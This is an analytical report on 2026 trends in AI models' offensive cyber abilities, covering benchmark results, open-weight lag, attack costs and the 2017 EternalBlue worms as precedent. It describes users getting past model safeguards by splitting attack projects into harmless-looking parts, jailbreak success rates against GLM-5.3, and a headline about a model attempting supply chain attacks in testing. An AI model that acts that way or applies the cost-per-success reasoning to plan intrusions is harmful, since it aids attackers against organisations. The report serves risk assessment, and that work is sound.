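On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later the same month, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a 7-month lead would mean completing tasks nearly three times as long as expected. This conversion is rough because the index doesn't measure task length.

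Epoch AI gives two reasons why many people had concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. First, some testers had used a version of Mythos Preview saved before training was complete, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to outside companies in April was much stronger. Second, many of the first comparisons used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, and the gap became clear only when harder tests, such as ExploitGym and ExploitBench, came out.

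This is good evidence that Mythos Preview was above trend, but it doesn't show exactly how far above. The trend line covers little more than a year, and much of the gap comes from four sets of tests. The intervals for the two models also overlap, so the evidence that both were above trend is stronger than the evidence that Mythos Preview was further above it.

A direct comparison supports this. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, cites a test on Firefox 147 in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced two fully working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. The gap is far larger than the index suggests, partly because the test gives no credit for exploits that almost work.

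### Discovery is harder to judge

Epoch found no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it counted CVEs instead. The number of high or critical CVEs at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview.

It also coincided with a rise in spending. Anthropic was offering up to $100 million of free model use through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, and OpenAI was funding similar work. Ten times as many searches with an old model might also have found many more flaws. Isolating the new model's effect would require running both models on the same code with the same budget, and the CVE counts don't come from such a comparison.

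Firefox's developers fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025. They fixed about 65 in each of February and March 2026, when they were using Opus 4.6 with a new harness (the software that directs a model's work), and 423 in April with Mythos Preview. Wiblin concludes that the harness and the new model each made a large difference. That seems right, although these figures don't control for the amount of computing either.

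Older models could find serious flaws. The security start-up AISLE reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This is limited evidence that those models can find flaws on their own, because recognising a flaw in code that someone has already singled out is easier than finding it among millions of lines.

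The result for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is more informative. Its maintainers had already run several AI scanners over the code, which is among the most heavily checked in the world. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. But curl is only one program, and it is unusually clean, so there may have been little left to find.

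Epoch AI thinks the practical advance in discovery was probably in sorting real flaws from false ones. Mythos Preview can often prove that a flaw is real by writing an exploit for it, and companies said it raised few false alarms. This saves people a great deal of checking, even if the model finds no more flaws than earlier ones did. Part of the apparent jump in discovery may therefore result from the jump in exploitation.

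### AISI's tests

One of AISI's two kinds of cyber test uses narrow tasks that each require one skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% on average and Mythos Preview 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The 2.8-point gap between the top two means little, because Mythos Preview's score is 4.4 points below the 73% that AISI had earlier published for it. Both models lead the previous generation by much more, at least 16 points.

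The other kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the range is The Last Ones, where the model must complete a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

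AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show that this is a real improvement on the earlier checkpoint's 3. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a range modelled on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before, so this result is clearer evidence of progress. Capability can therefore rise noticeably between checkpoints of the same model, and a chart with one point per model will not show the change.

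GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts by AISI's later count. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) notes that Anthropic had expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills, but it took less than one month.

These ranges are easier than real networks. The model starts with access to the network, and no defenders are watching for intruders or trying to stop them. Some common defensive tools are missing, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but could not tell from the test whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

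### Two readings of the same record

In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a committee of the US Congress in June that the newest models' cyber skills did not come from a sudden jump. Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members include Anthropic and OpenAI. He first cited a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview then scored 93%, which Meserole called only slightly above the forecast.

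The six-point difference is larger than it looks because points are hard to gain near the top of the scale. By the formula above, going from 87% to 93% takes nearly half as much extra ability as going from 60% to 87%, which was expected to take a year. Mythos Preview came out only a few months after the date of the forecast, so it is somewhat ahead of trend even in this example.

Meserole's other evidence is about discovering vulnerabilities. In 2024 an AI system found a flaw in the SQLite database program during a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2025 researchers at Berkeley used then-current models to find 15 zero-days, and Google's Big Sleep system found about 20. These cases support the view that discovery had been improving for some time, which is roughly what Epoch found, and they don't contradict Epoch's result on exploitation. Treating discovery and exploitation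 as separate skills resolves most of the apparent conflict between the testimony and Anthropic's claim.

The rest may come from thresholds, since steady progress can produce a sudden change in results if a task requires a minimum level of skill. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an example from the blogger Scott Alexander in *Claude Mythos #3*. Suppose an AI starts with an IQ of 100 and gains one point a year, and we measure the share of tasks requiring an IQ of 120 that it can do. The score stays at zero for almost 20 years and then jumps to 100%, although the AI improved no faster that year than in any other.

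Steady improvement on individual steps can also produce a jump in the share of long attacks a model completes. A model that gets each of 32 independent steps right 90% of the time completes the whole attack in 3% of runs. At 95% per step it completes 19%, and at 98% it completes 52%. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Mythos Preview got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. That gain is modest, but Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three in ten runs, while Opus 4.6 completed it in none.

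The number of steps completed is the better measure for forecasting, because it rises before the first complete attack and gives some warning. The number of completed attacks is more closely tied to losses, since a criminal who gets two-thirds of the way through a ransomware attack usually earns nothing. It can therefore be true both that progress was predictable and that its practical effect arrived suddenly.

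Threshold effects don't fully explain the jump, because Mythos Preview was also above the trend line on Epoch's index, which is designed to correct for the way test scores bunch at the top and bottom of the scale. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic had worked out how to train a larger model usefully, so Mythos Preview gained from its size as well as from the usual progress over time. If so, it was on trend for a model of its size, but the ability to build one that large was itself a break from the trend.

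### A jump or a steeper trend

A model that performs above the old trend could be a one-off or the first sign of a steeper trend. Later models would fall back towards the old trend in the first case and move further above it in the second. The length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long human experts take to do them, gives some evidence of which is happening.

Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, found that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every five months, and that the best models in June 2025 could do six-minute tasks half the time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a later study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research, in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex managed three-hour tasks half the time. The two results aren't comparable, because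 Peters gave models a single attempt, while Lyptus let them use up to two million tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. Combining them would imply a doubling about every seven weeks, much faster than either study found, so only the rate within a single study is good evidence of the trend.

The newest estimate of the doubling time, from the evaluation group METR, is about 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, November 2026). METR's tasks are mostly software work, which overlaps with hacking but is broader.

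| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, on Lyptus: since 2019 | Cyber | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus: since 2024 | Cyber | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Peters, June 2025 | Cyber | 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Mostly software | 3.6 months | 10 times |

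The AISI and Lyptus estimates both show faster growth in recent years. Small differences in doubling time matter a great deal because they compound. Someone planning in November 2025 with AISI's eight-month doubling time would have expected task lengths to grow nearly threefold in a year, about half the growth implied by AISI's estimate three months later.

AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded its 4.7-month trend, but that it could not tell whether they were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. Its tests were nearly too easy to measure further improvement. Only six tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps this limit low so that it can compare models over time. Without it, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length.

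### From Mythos Preview to December 2026

The models released since then have not fallen back towards the earlier trend. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for AI developers, has a benchmark of long attacks called CyScenarioBench. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs, and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, succeeded in 36.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, succeeded in 27%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 59% success rate for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 4 September.

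That success rate was more than double that of OpenAI's previous model from about two months earlier, and 1.6 times that of Mythos 5 from three months earlier. The choice of baseline also mattered in April, when the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that Mythos Preview broke the trend for Anthropic's models but not for the industry, because earlier Claude models had lagged behind OpenAI's on general tests. Mowshowitz preferred to compare Claude models with each other because they share the same weaknesses. The industry-wide comparison is more useful for cyber risk, because attackers can choose whichever model is best for them.

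Irregular also gave both OpenAI models 226 challenges on real, current software and devices, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. This is better evidence on discovery than the CVE counts because both models faced the same targets. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that its predecessor missed. One was in a widely used database program and let an attacker run commands on the server. Another was in a common browser, but the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, a protective barrier that a real attacker would also have to bypass.

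The improvement was uneven. Neither model solved any of the challenges in the hardest group, and on tasks that involve avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. A model can therefore get much better at breaking into systems while barely improving at staying hidden, a skill that matters most on monitored networks.

New tests quickly become too easy to measure further progress. In June, ExploitBench was one of the hard tests that showed the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on it by September. The blogger Goryachev gives the previous model's score as 78.5%.

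Zero Energy, the AISI range with no planted way in, was solved at least as quickly. AISI spent five months building it, partly with the security firm SpecterOps, and expected it to stay difficult for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, although Thesis9 notes that it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. GPT-6 Astra then solved the range in all 11 of its completed runs. AISI saw the two Astra models form theories about the network, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen before in its ranges.

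A pass-or-fail test can't show how much the underlying ability changed, even when results go from no successes to all successes in one generation. Once every run succeeds, time and cost are more informative. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about ten weeks later. The time fell by almost two-thirds and the cost by about 60%. The NCSC, Britain's cyber defence agency, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). By early December, AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on the Zero Energy range, so the results can't yet show how Claude Mythos 5.2, Gemini 4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro compare.

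Open-weight models follow the same path some months later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the delay at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. Both dates precede the jump to Mythos Preview, so the tests can't show how long open-weight developers will need to repeat it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch's index later put GLM-5.3, the next version, six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

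## When one new model would raise risk sharply

A jump in capability raises losses only if attackers can use it to do something they couldn't do before. The argument that one new model could cause a sharp shift rests on four premises:

1. The model is much more capable than anything attackers could already use.
2. Attackers can get access to it.
3. The ability it supplies was the binding constraint on profitable or damaging attacks, meaning the step or resource whose scarcity limited how many succeeded.
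4. Defenders cannot respond before losses rise.

All four premises must be true for risk to rise sharply, so a sharp rise is less likely than any one of them. If each premise has a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of a sharp rise is only 24% (0.7⁴). Losses can still rise if a premise fails, but the rise would probably be smaller or slower.

The baseline in the first premise is the tools attackers already have, not the best model in any laboratory. An open-weight model can be months behind the frontier and still be far better than what most criminals had the day before its release.

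### Whether the model adds anything new

Claude Mythos Preview, about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, is the best-documented candidate so far. The blogger foxphilip, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, sees it as an example of a threshold effect. For years people could fairly answer warnings by saying that nobody had seen much real-world harm, and that answer stays reasonable until the threshold is passed. The blogger also points out that withholding a model that cost over $1 billion to train means giving up a lot of income, which would be an expensive way to get publicity. This is a good reason to think Anthropic believed its own warning, but a weaker reason to think the warning was correct.

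Sceptics reply that attackers could already do most of this with older models and a good harness. O'Connor and Roccia, in *Mythos*, published by the security training organisation SANS, cite researchers who put a mid-tier open-weight model in a harness of several cooperating agents. This system found ten previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser, including two critical ones that let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. O'Connor and Roccia also note that Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 only modestly on ExploitGym, with 157 working exploits to 120, and think a bit more engineering would close the gap.

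O'Connor and Roccia concede that the new model greatly reduces the engineering needed to find browser flaws. Few criminals can build a multi-agent system for that purpose. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports that a researcher with early access to Mythos Preview told Reuters it finds more flaws than earlier models did, from simpler instructions. A model can therefore raise economy-wide risk by letting many more people do what the best attackers already can, even if those attackers gain no new abilities.

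Risk could also rise sharply without a new model. When an expert publishes a good harness, everyone else can use it, and free tools already let ordinary coding agents find flaws. Losses after such a release could be just as large, but it would be wrong to attribute them to a particular model.

### How attackers get access

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations. A model with such restricted access adds almost nothing to criminals' abilities unless someone leaks it, misuses an account or builds an equivalent. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class whose safeguards pass suspicious requests to a weaker model. O'Connor and Roccia found that even trivial security questions triggered the switch, but they could still get some work done by splitting a project into parts that didn't look like security research. Criminals can do that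 too, though it takes time and they have to understand the attack well enough to split it up.

Safeguards have failed against determined users before. Chinese state hackers used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of an operation in 2025, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* by IAPS, a Washington think tank. Rivals can also copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Fable.

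If the accusation is true, Anthropic's safeguards still seem to have limited what Moonshot could copy. They block advanced hacking requests, so training on Fable's answers would have improved Kimi K3's programming a lot but its ability to write exploits only a little. That would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on exploit tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, found that the model never managed to run its own code on the target in 41 exploit tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

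Restrictions on a closed model delay wider access to its cyber capabilities only until an open-weight model catches up, which currently takes about five months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model whose weights came out in November with a closed one from June. The two performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger security, and neither completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July, when it estimated four to seven months.

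Estimates of the lag in general ability vary more. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. For the open-weight leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, that was 64 days before its weights came out, or 93 days before 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true lag could be longer, because developers may have had private models that reached these scores earlier. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot tune their models to. Three months is therefore probably too short an estimate for hacking, which closed developers also try to keep out of their models' answers.

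Soon after Mythos Preview was announced, commentators disagreed about how long its restrictions would matter. The *5 Takes* post described one to two years as a realistic time for open-weight models to catch up. Because Chinese models then trailed American ones by seven months, IAPS predicted a Chinese equivalent by November 2026, which turned out to be about right.

### Removing attack material from an open-weight model

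Open-weight developers cannot monitor users or withdraw a model, so they have to limit its abilities before publishing it. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

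The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only a little over a quarter of the ability gained since Kimi K3, according to the formula that relates test scores to ability. Much of the skill needed to exploit software is ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep.

An attacker can also get the missing ability from another model, such as DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test. Anyone with enough computing power can also train Kimi further on attack material. Hardware is a more practical obstacle, because Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Most criminals would have to rent servers or use someone else's copy.

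### What an attack costs

The Bank for International Settlements assumes that a complete attack, from first contact to final goal, uses about 100 million tokens. It estimates that the computing would cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much on other frontier models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and as little as $50 to $100 on cheap models such as Grok or DeepSeek.

These figures are for attempts, but a criminal cares about the cost of a success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it works. The table uses the middle of each BIS range and two success rates. A later version of Mythos Preview achieved the higher rate, 60%, on AISI's 32-step simulated company network. The lower rate, 6.4%, is SaferAI's estimate for ransomware attacks made without AI against smaller firms.

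| Model | Cost per attempt | Cost per success at 60% | Cost per success at 6.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | $7,500 | $12,500 | $117,000 |
| Other frontier models | $1,500 | $2,500 | $23,000 |
| Cheap models | $75 | $125 | $1,200 |

The average ransom in SaferAI's scenario is $165,000, counting victims who pay nothing. At the lower success rate, the compute for each successful attack would cost about 70% of that with Mythos Preview and less than 1% with a cheap model. Many attempts fail before using 100 million tokens, so the actual cost per success would be lower.

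But a cheap model won't succeed as often as an expensive one. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 completed the simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven. At those rates, an attacker using Kimi K3 needs about ten attempts per success instead of one or two, and saves money only if each attempt costs less than about a sixth as much as an attempt with one of the better models. A model that costs $75 per attempt could cost less per success than Mythos Preview even if it succeeded only once in about 170 attempts.

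That makes cheap models look better than they are, because repeated attempts help only if failures are partly bad luck. A model that lacks a necessary skill will fail at the same step every time. Failed attempts can also alert the victim or use up a stolen password. Suppose each attempt requires $500 of bought access to the victim's network in addition to computing. The cheap model must then succeed much more often, about once in 23 attempts, to match Mythos Preview.

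The BIS figures may also be too high. When AISI ran attacks of up to 100 million tokens, each cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 on the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's costs may be lower partly because developers charge much less for text a model has already read, and long attacks involve a lot of rereading. If Mythos Preview costs five times as much to run as Opus 4.6, as IAPS estimates, a similar attack would cost about $425. At that price, computing would be a minor expense for a ransomware gang even if only 6.4% of attacks succeeded.

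The price matters more for small targets. An attack that earns $200 on average isn't worth $425 of computing, but it is worth $1.19 if the cheap model succeeds often enough. Attackers can also save money by using a cheap model for routine steps and a better one only for the hard step. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

### What was holding attackers back

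How much a new skill changes the risk depends on what attackers want. BIS distinguishes criminal groups seeking money, states seeking secrets, disruption or strategic advantage, firms spying on competitors, and individuals motivated by profit, fame or ideology. A ransomware gang earns nothing until a victim pays and the gang has moved the money somewhere safe. Someone who only wants to wipe a company's computers doesn't need to do either. Technical skill is therefore more likely to be the main obstacle for attackers who want to cause damage than for those who want money.

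Many practitioners doubt that a lack of skill limits cybercrime. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI official now at the security firm Halcyon, told Reuters that attackers had become very good without AI, that some ransomware attacks took less than an hour, and that most threats did not involve AI. Criminals can already log in with stolen passwords or exploit known flaws in unpatched systems. Only about 29% of ransomware attacks begin with a software flaw, so if AI doubled the number that begin this way and changed nothing else, total attacks would rise by about 29%.

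Extracting money also takes work. Suppose a group of gangs can break into 200 firms a year and has enough negotiators and money launderers to handle 300. If AI lets the gangs break into 2,000, the number of firms they can collect money from rises only to 300, because they lack the people to handle more. They would gain from choosing richer victims, but most of the new break-ins would earn them nothing.

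*Offense at Scale*, by the security firm Irregular, takes the opposite view. It argues that most defences rely on attacker scarcity, the assumption that expert attackers are too few to put many targets under serious pressure at once. A software company with 50 employees may have weak defences and still face little risk of an expert intrusion, because the experts have better targets. If AI supplies the expertise, the company loses that protection even though nothing about the company has changed. AI only has to speed up the steps where attackers used to wait for a specialist, not carry out the whole attack.

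A case from early 2026 supports this. IAPS describes a single attacker who reportedly used AI for reconnaissance, adapting exploits and copying data in a campaign against nine Mexican government organisations. In under two months, the attacker got into hundreds of internal servers and took hundreds of millions of citizens' records. That would normally be a lot of work for one person, which suggests that a shortage of skilled labour had been limiting such intrusions. IAPS doesn't report how much the attacker earned, so the case provides little evidence about how easily attackers can turn such intrusions into money.

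The two views are mostly about different attacks. Criminals who log in with stolen passwords and extort whoever they find are held back more by a shortage of victims who will pay than by a lack of skill. Planned intrusions into well-run organisations need experts, and a new model could ease that shortage. But those intrusions cause only part of the losses. If flaws were behind 29% of the roughly $200 billion that businesses and public bodies lose each year, as they are for ransomware, they would account for about $58 billion. Losses from attacks that exploit flaws would have to nearly triple to add $100 billion.

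That calculation probably understates what AI can do, since a model that moves through a network on its own also helps an attacker who got in with a password. Models might take over some of the negotiating as well. The calculation still shows why a very large rise in exploit-writing ability can produce a much smaller rise in total losses.

### Whether defenders can respond in time

A security fix protects users only once they install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, after the developers had published the fixes in the browser's code but before they had released them in an update. Even users who installed every update immediately were therefore exposed.

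Defenders can also use these models, sometimes before attackers get them, and they can stop an attack without fixing every flaw. They can disconnect a vulnerable system or block suspicious traffic while they wait for a patch. This works best for organisations that have the staff to do it. The early Mythos user who spoke to Reuters said that finding flaws was no longer the hard part, and that most organisations were not ready to check, rank and fix so many of them without breaking their systems. BIS adds that a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in.

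The fourth premise is therefore most plausible in the first weeks after attackers get a model, and for organisations that were already slow to fix known flaws.

### A model slightly better than its rivals

A new model that writes a few more working exploits than its competitors, with similar safeguards and at a similar price, adds little risk, because attackers who couldn't use it would use another. Even a model that briefly leads by a wide margin adds little if a rival soon catches up. Suppose an ability eventually added $100 billion a year to losses, and a second model offered it one month after the first. The first model would be responsible for at most one month of those losses, or about $8 billion. The real figure would be lower, since criminals need time to adopt new tools.

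A slightly better model could raise risk sharply if it passed a threshold, for example by completing long attacks in which other models always fail near the end. It could also do so if it were far cheaper, because small victims would then be worth attacking. In both cases, the advantage would have to last longer than a few weeks.

### A strong open-weight model without safeguards

This has already happened, at least approximately. In late summer 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but their conclusion is consistent with other tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the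 frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, on offensive hacking tasks and found that it refused none of them.

GLM-5.3 was also close to Mythos Preview in ability. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, counts 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be chance. The release therefore almost completely met the second premise and went a long way towards meeting the first, since no model that strong had been freely available before.

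If the argument for a sharp shift is right, losses should have begun to rise soon after GLM-5.3's release. Blanco reports that by 6 October, more than a month later, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert took as evidence against banning open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against the idea that such a release causes immediate disaster, but much weaker evidence against a rise in losses over several months. Criminals running a model on their own servers leave no record with its developer, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, if any.

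The third premise is the weakest premise here. GLM-5.3 greatly increased the supply of exploits, so it should mainly have helped attackers who had been short of them. That would probably mean more attacks through recently published flaws, with a smaller effect on crimes that start with a stolen password. Even that increase would be hard to trace to GLM-5.3, because similar models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, came out within weeks.

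### A strong model held by one state

A state that keeps a model to itself gives no help to ordinary criminals, so this case would probably add little to losses in a normal year. Intelligence agencies generally want to go unnoticed, and quietly copying documents causes few of the costs recorded in surveys of firms. The danger is mostly from rare, very large losses. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a conflict in which the state would use its access for sabotage, and a better model raises the resulting damage from $100 billion to $500 billion. Expected losses would rise by only $8 billion a year, but the extra damage would all fall in the one year in 50, on average, when such a conflict occurs.

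IAPS argues that a new model could remove states' binding constraint, though this isn't obvious, because states have long been able to find or buy zero-days. With the model and enough computing power, a state could search a target's particular software for new flaws whenever it needed them, instead of relying on a stockpile. This ability is more valuable if no one else has the model, because the flaws can stay secret and unpatched for longer. When many people have similar models, they tend to find and report the same flaws, which makes a secret zero-day less useful.

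Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. Booz Allen is a consultancy that recommends large US investments in this area, and its report doesn't establish that the tools used an exclusive model. The reported attacks do suggest that states will use such systems when they have them.

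Governments can also make a private company's model exclusive by restricting who can use it. In June 2026 a US export-control directive barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so both models went offline worldwide. O'Connor and Roccia say the government lifted the controls less than three weeks later. Mythos 5 then returned only to a vetted set of US organisations. If the restriction had lasted, foreign defenders would have lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, while any state with a comparable private model could have kept searching for those flaws.

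## Attacks that hit many organisations at once

State sabotage, like any attack that hits many organisations at once, would add little to losses in most years and a great deal in a few. In the invented economy of 10,000 firms, expected losses were $100 million a year whether attacks were independent or one shared flaw exposed every firm, but with the shared flaw, all the losses occurred in one year in 100.

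Even a weak correlation between firms' losses makes the total much less predictable. Suppose an economy has 10,000 firms, and the standard deviation of their total annual losses (a measure of how far a typical year strays from the average) is about $10 million if attacks are independent. If the correlation between any two firms' losses is instead just 0.01, on a scale where 1 means they always move together, the standard deviation is about $100 million. Nobody would notice a correlation that small by comparing two firms, but 10,000 firms make up about 50 million pairs, and each pair adds a little to the variation in the total.

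Losses can be linked through a common exposure, which is a program, supplier or service that many organisations rely on. A flaw in it affects them all directly. Losses can also be linked through a cascade, in which disruption spreads from the attacked organisations to others that the attackers never touched, such as a factory that stops because its supplier cannot deliver.

### The 2017 leak

The closest historical precedent for a sudden release of attack capability is the 2017 leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in an old file-sharing feature of Windows. NSA analysts had spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing the exploit, and the agency then used it secretly for at least five years. After a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it, the NSA warned Microsoft, which published a patch on 14 March 2017.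 A month later, the Shadow Brokers put EternalBlue and other tools online.

Two destructive worms soon followed. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another, so its makers don't have to break into each one. North Korea's WannaCry appeared 28 days after the leak and infected about 230,000 computers in about its first seven hours. Russia's NotPetya appeared 74 days after the leak. It entered networks through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that 80% of Ukrainian firms used, and infected about 670,000 computers. It spread only within networks, but some multinationals had connected their Ukrainian offices to their other networks, so it also crippled companies such as the shipping line Maersk.

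The NotPetya worm hit companies through a common exposure, and the losses then cascaded to other businesses. Crosignani and colleagues, whose work GovAI uses in its study of AI-enabled worms, found that eight companies hit directly lost $1.8 billion, while uninfected businesses further down their supply chains lost $7.3 billion in revenue, about four times as much.

GovAI estimates, with some uncertainty, that NotPetya caused about $10 billion in total damage and WannaCry $1 billion to $4 billion. The NotPetya estimate could be too high because rivals may have gained some of the $7.3 billion that companies lost. It could also be too low because it leaves out governments and Ukrainian companies, and three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. A rougher calculation, based on the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the worm cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, puts NotPetya's worldwide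 damage at $2.6 billion.

The timing suggests that a lack of exploits had been holding the attackers back. NotPetya's makers had started work in December 2016, and in February 2017 security researchers found an early version of WannaCry that could not yet spread by itself. Both teams were already building their malware when the leaked tools gave them a powerful way to spread it. Russia may also have had similar exploits of its own but was saving them for spying. It would have lost little by using tools that were already public and that Microsoft had already patched against. Under either explanation, the leak let a state launch a large attack without having to find new exploits or use up its own.

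Ordinary hackers did not release a wave of destructive worms after the leak, even though anyone could download the tools. WannaCry's code was full of mistakes despite coming from state hackers, which suggests that the parts of a worm the leak didn't supply are also hard to build. Anyone who took more than a few months to build one would have found that most users had already installed the patch. An unidentified developer did release a third worm, EternalRocks, which used seven of the leaked tools, but it had no destructive payload and the developer shut it down after press attention.

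From these two worms, GovAI calculates a 13% yearly chance of a worm causing at least $1 billion in damage, and an average loss of around $1 billion a year since 2009. But both worms came in the same year and used the same leak. Counting them as one event in 17 years would put the yearly chance closer to 6%, with a larger loss per event.

### How much worse it could have been

Luck and design limited both worms. WannaCry checked whether a certain web address existed and stopped encrypting files if it did. A researcher noticed this and registered the address, which ended most of the damage. NotPetya's makers had aimed it at Ukraine. GovAI compares several estimates of what versions without these limits might have cost in 2017:

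| Method | Implied damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps doubling every 1.2 hours for eight more hours | $210 billion | Ignores defenders disconnecting their systems |
| The world loses 0.5% of GDP, as Ukraine reportedly did | $408 billion | Nobody can verify the Ukrainian figure |
| A worm destroys 5% of the world's 2 billion computers, at $500 each | $25 billion | Counts only replacement costs |
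| Scenarios by the insurance market Lloyd's | $85 billion to $193 billion | The worm arrives by email, and parts of the method are unpublished |

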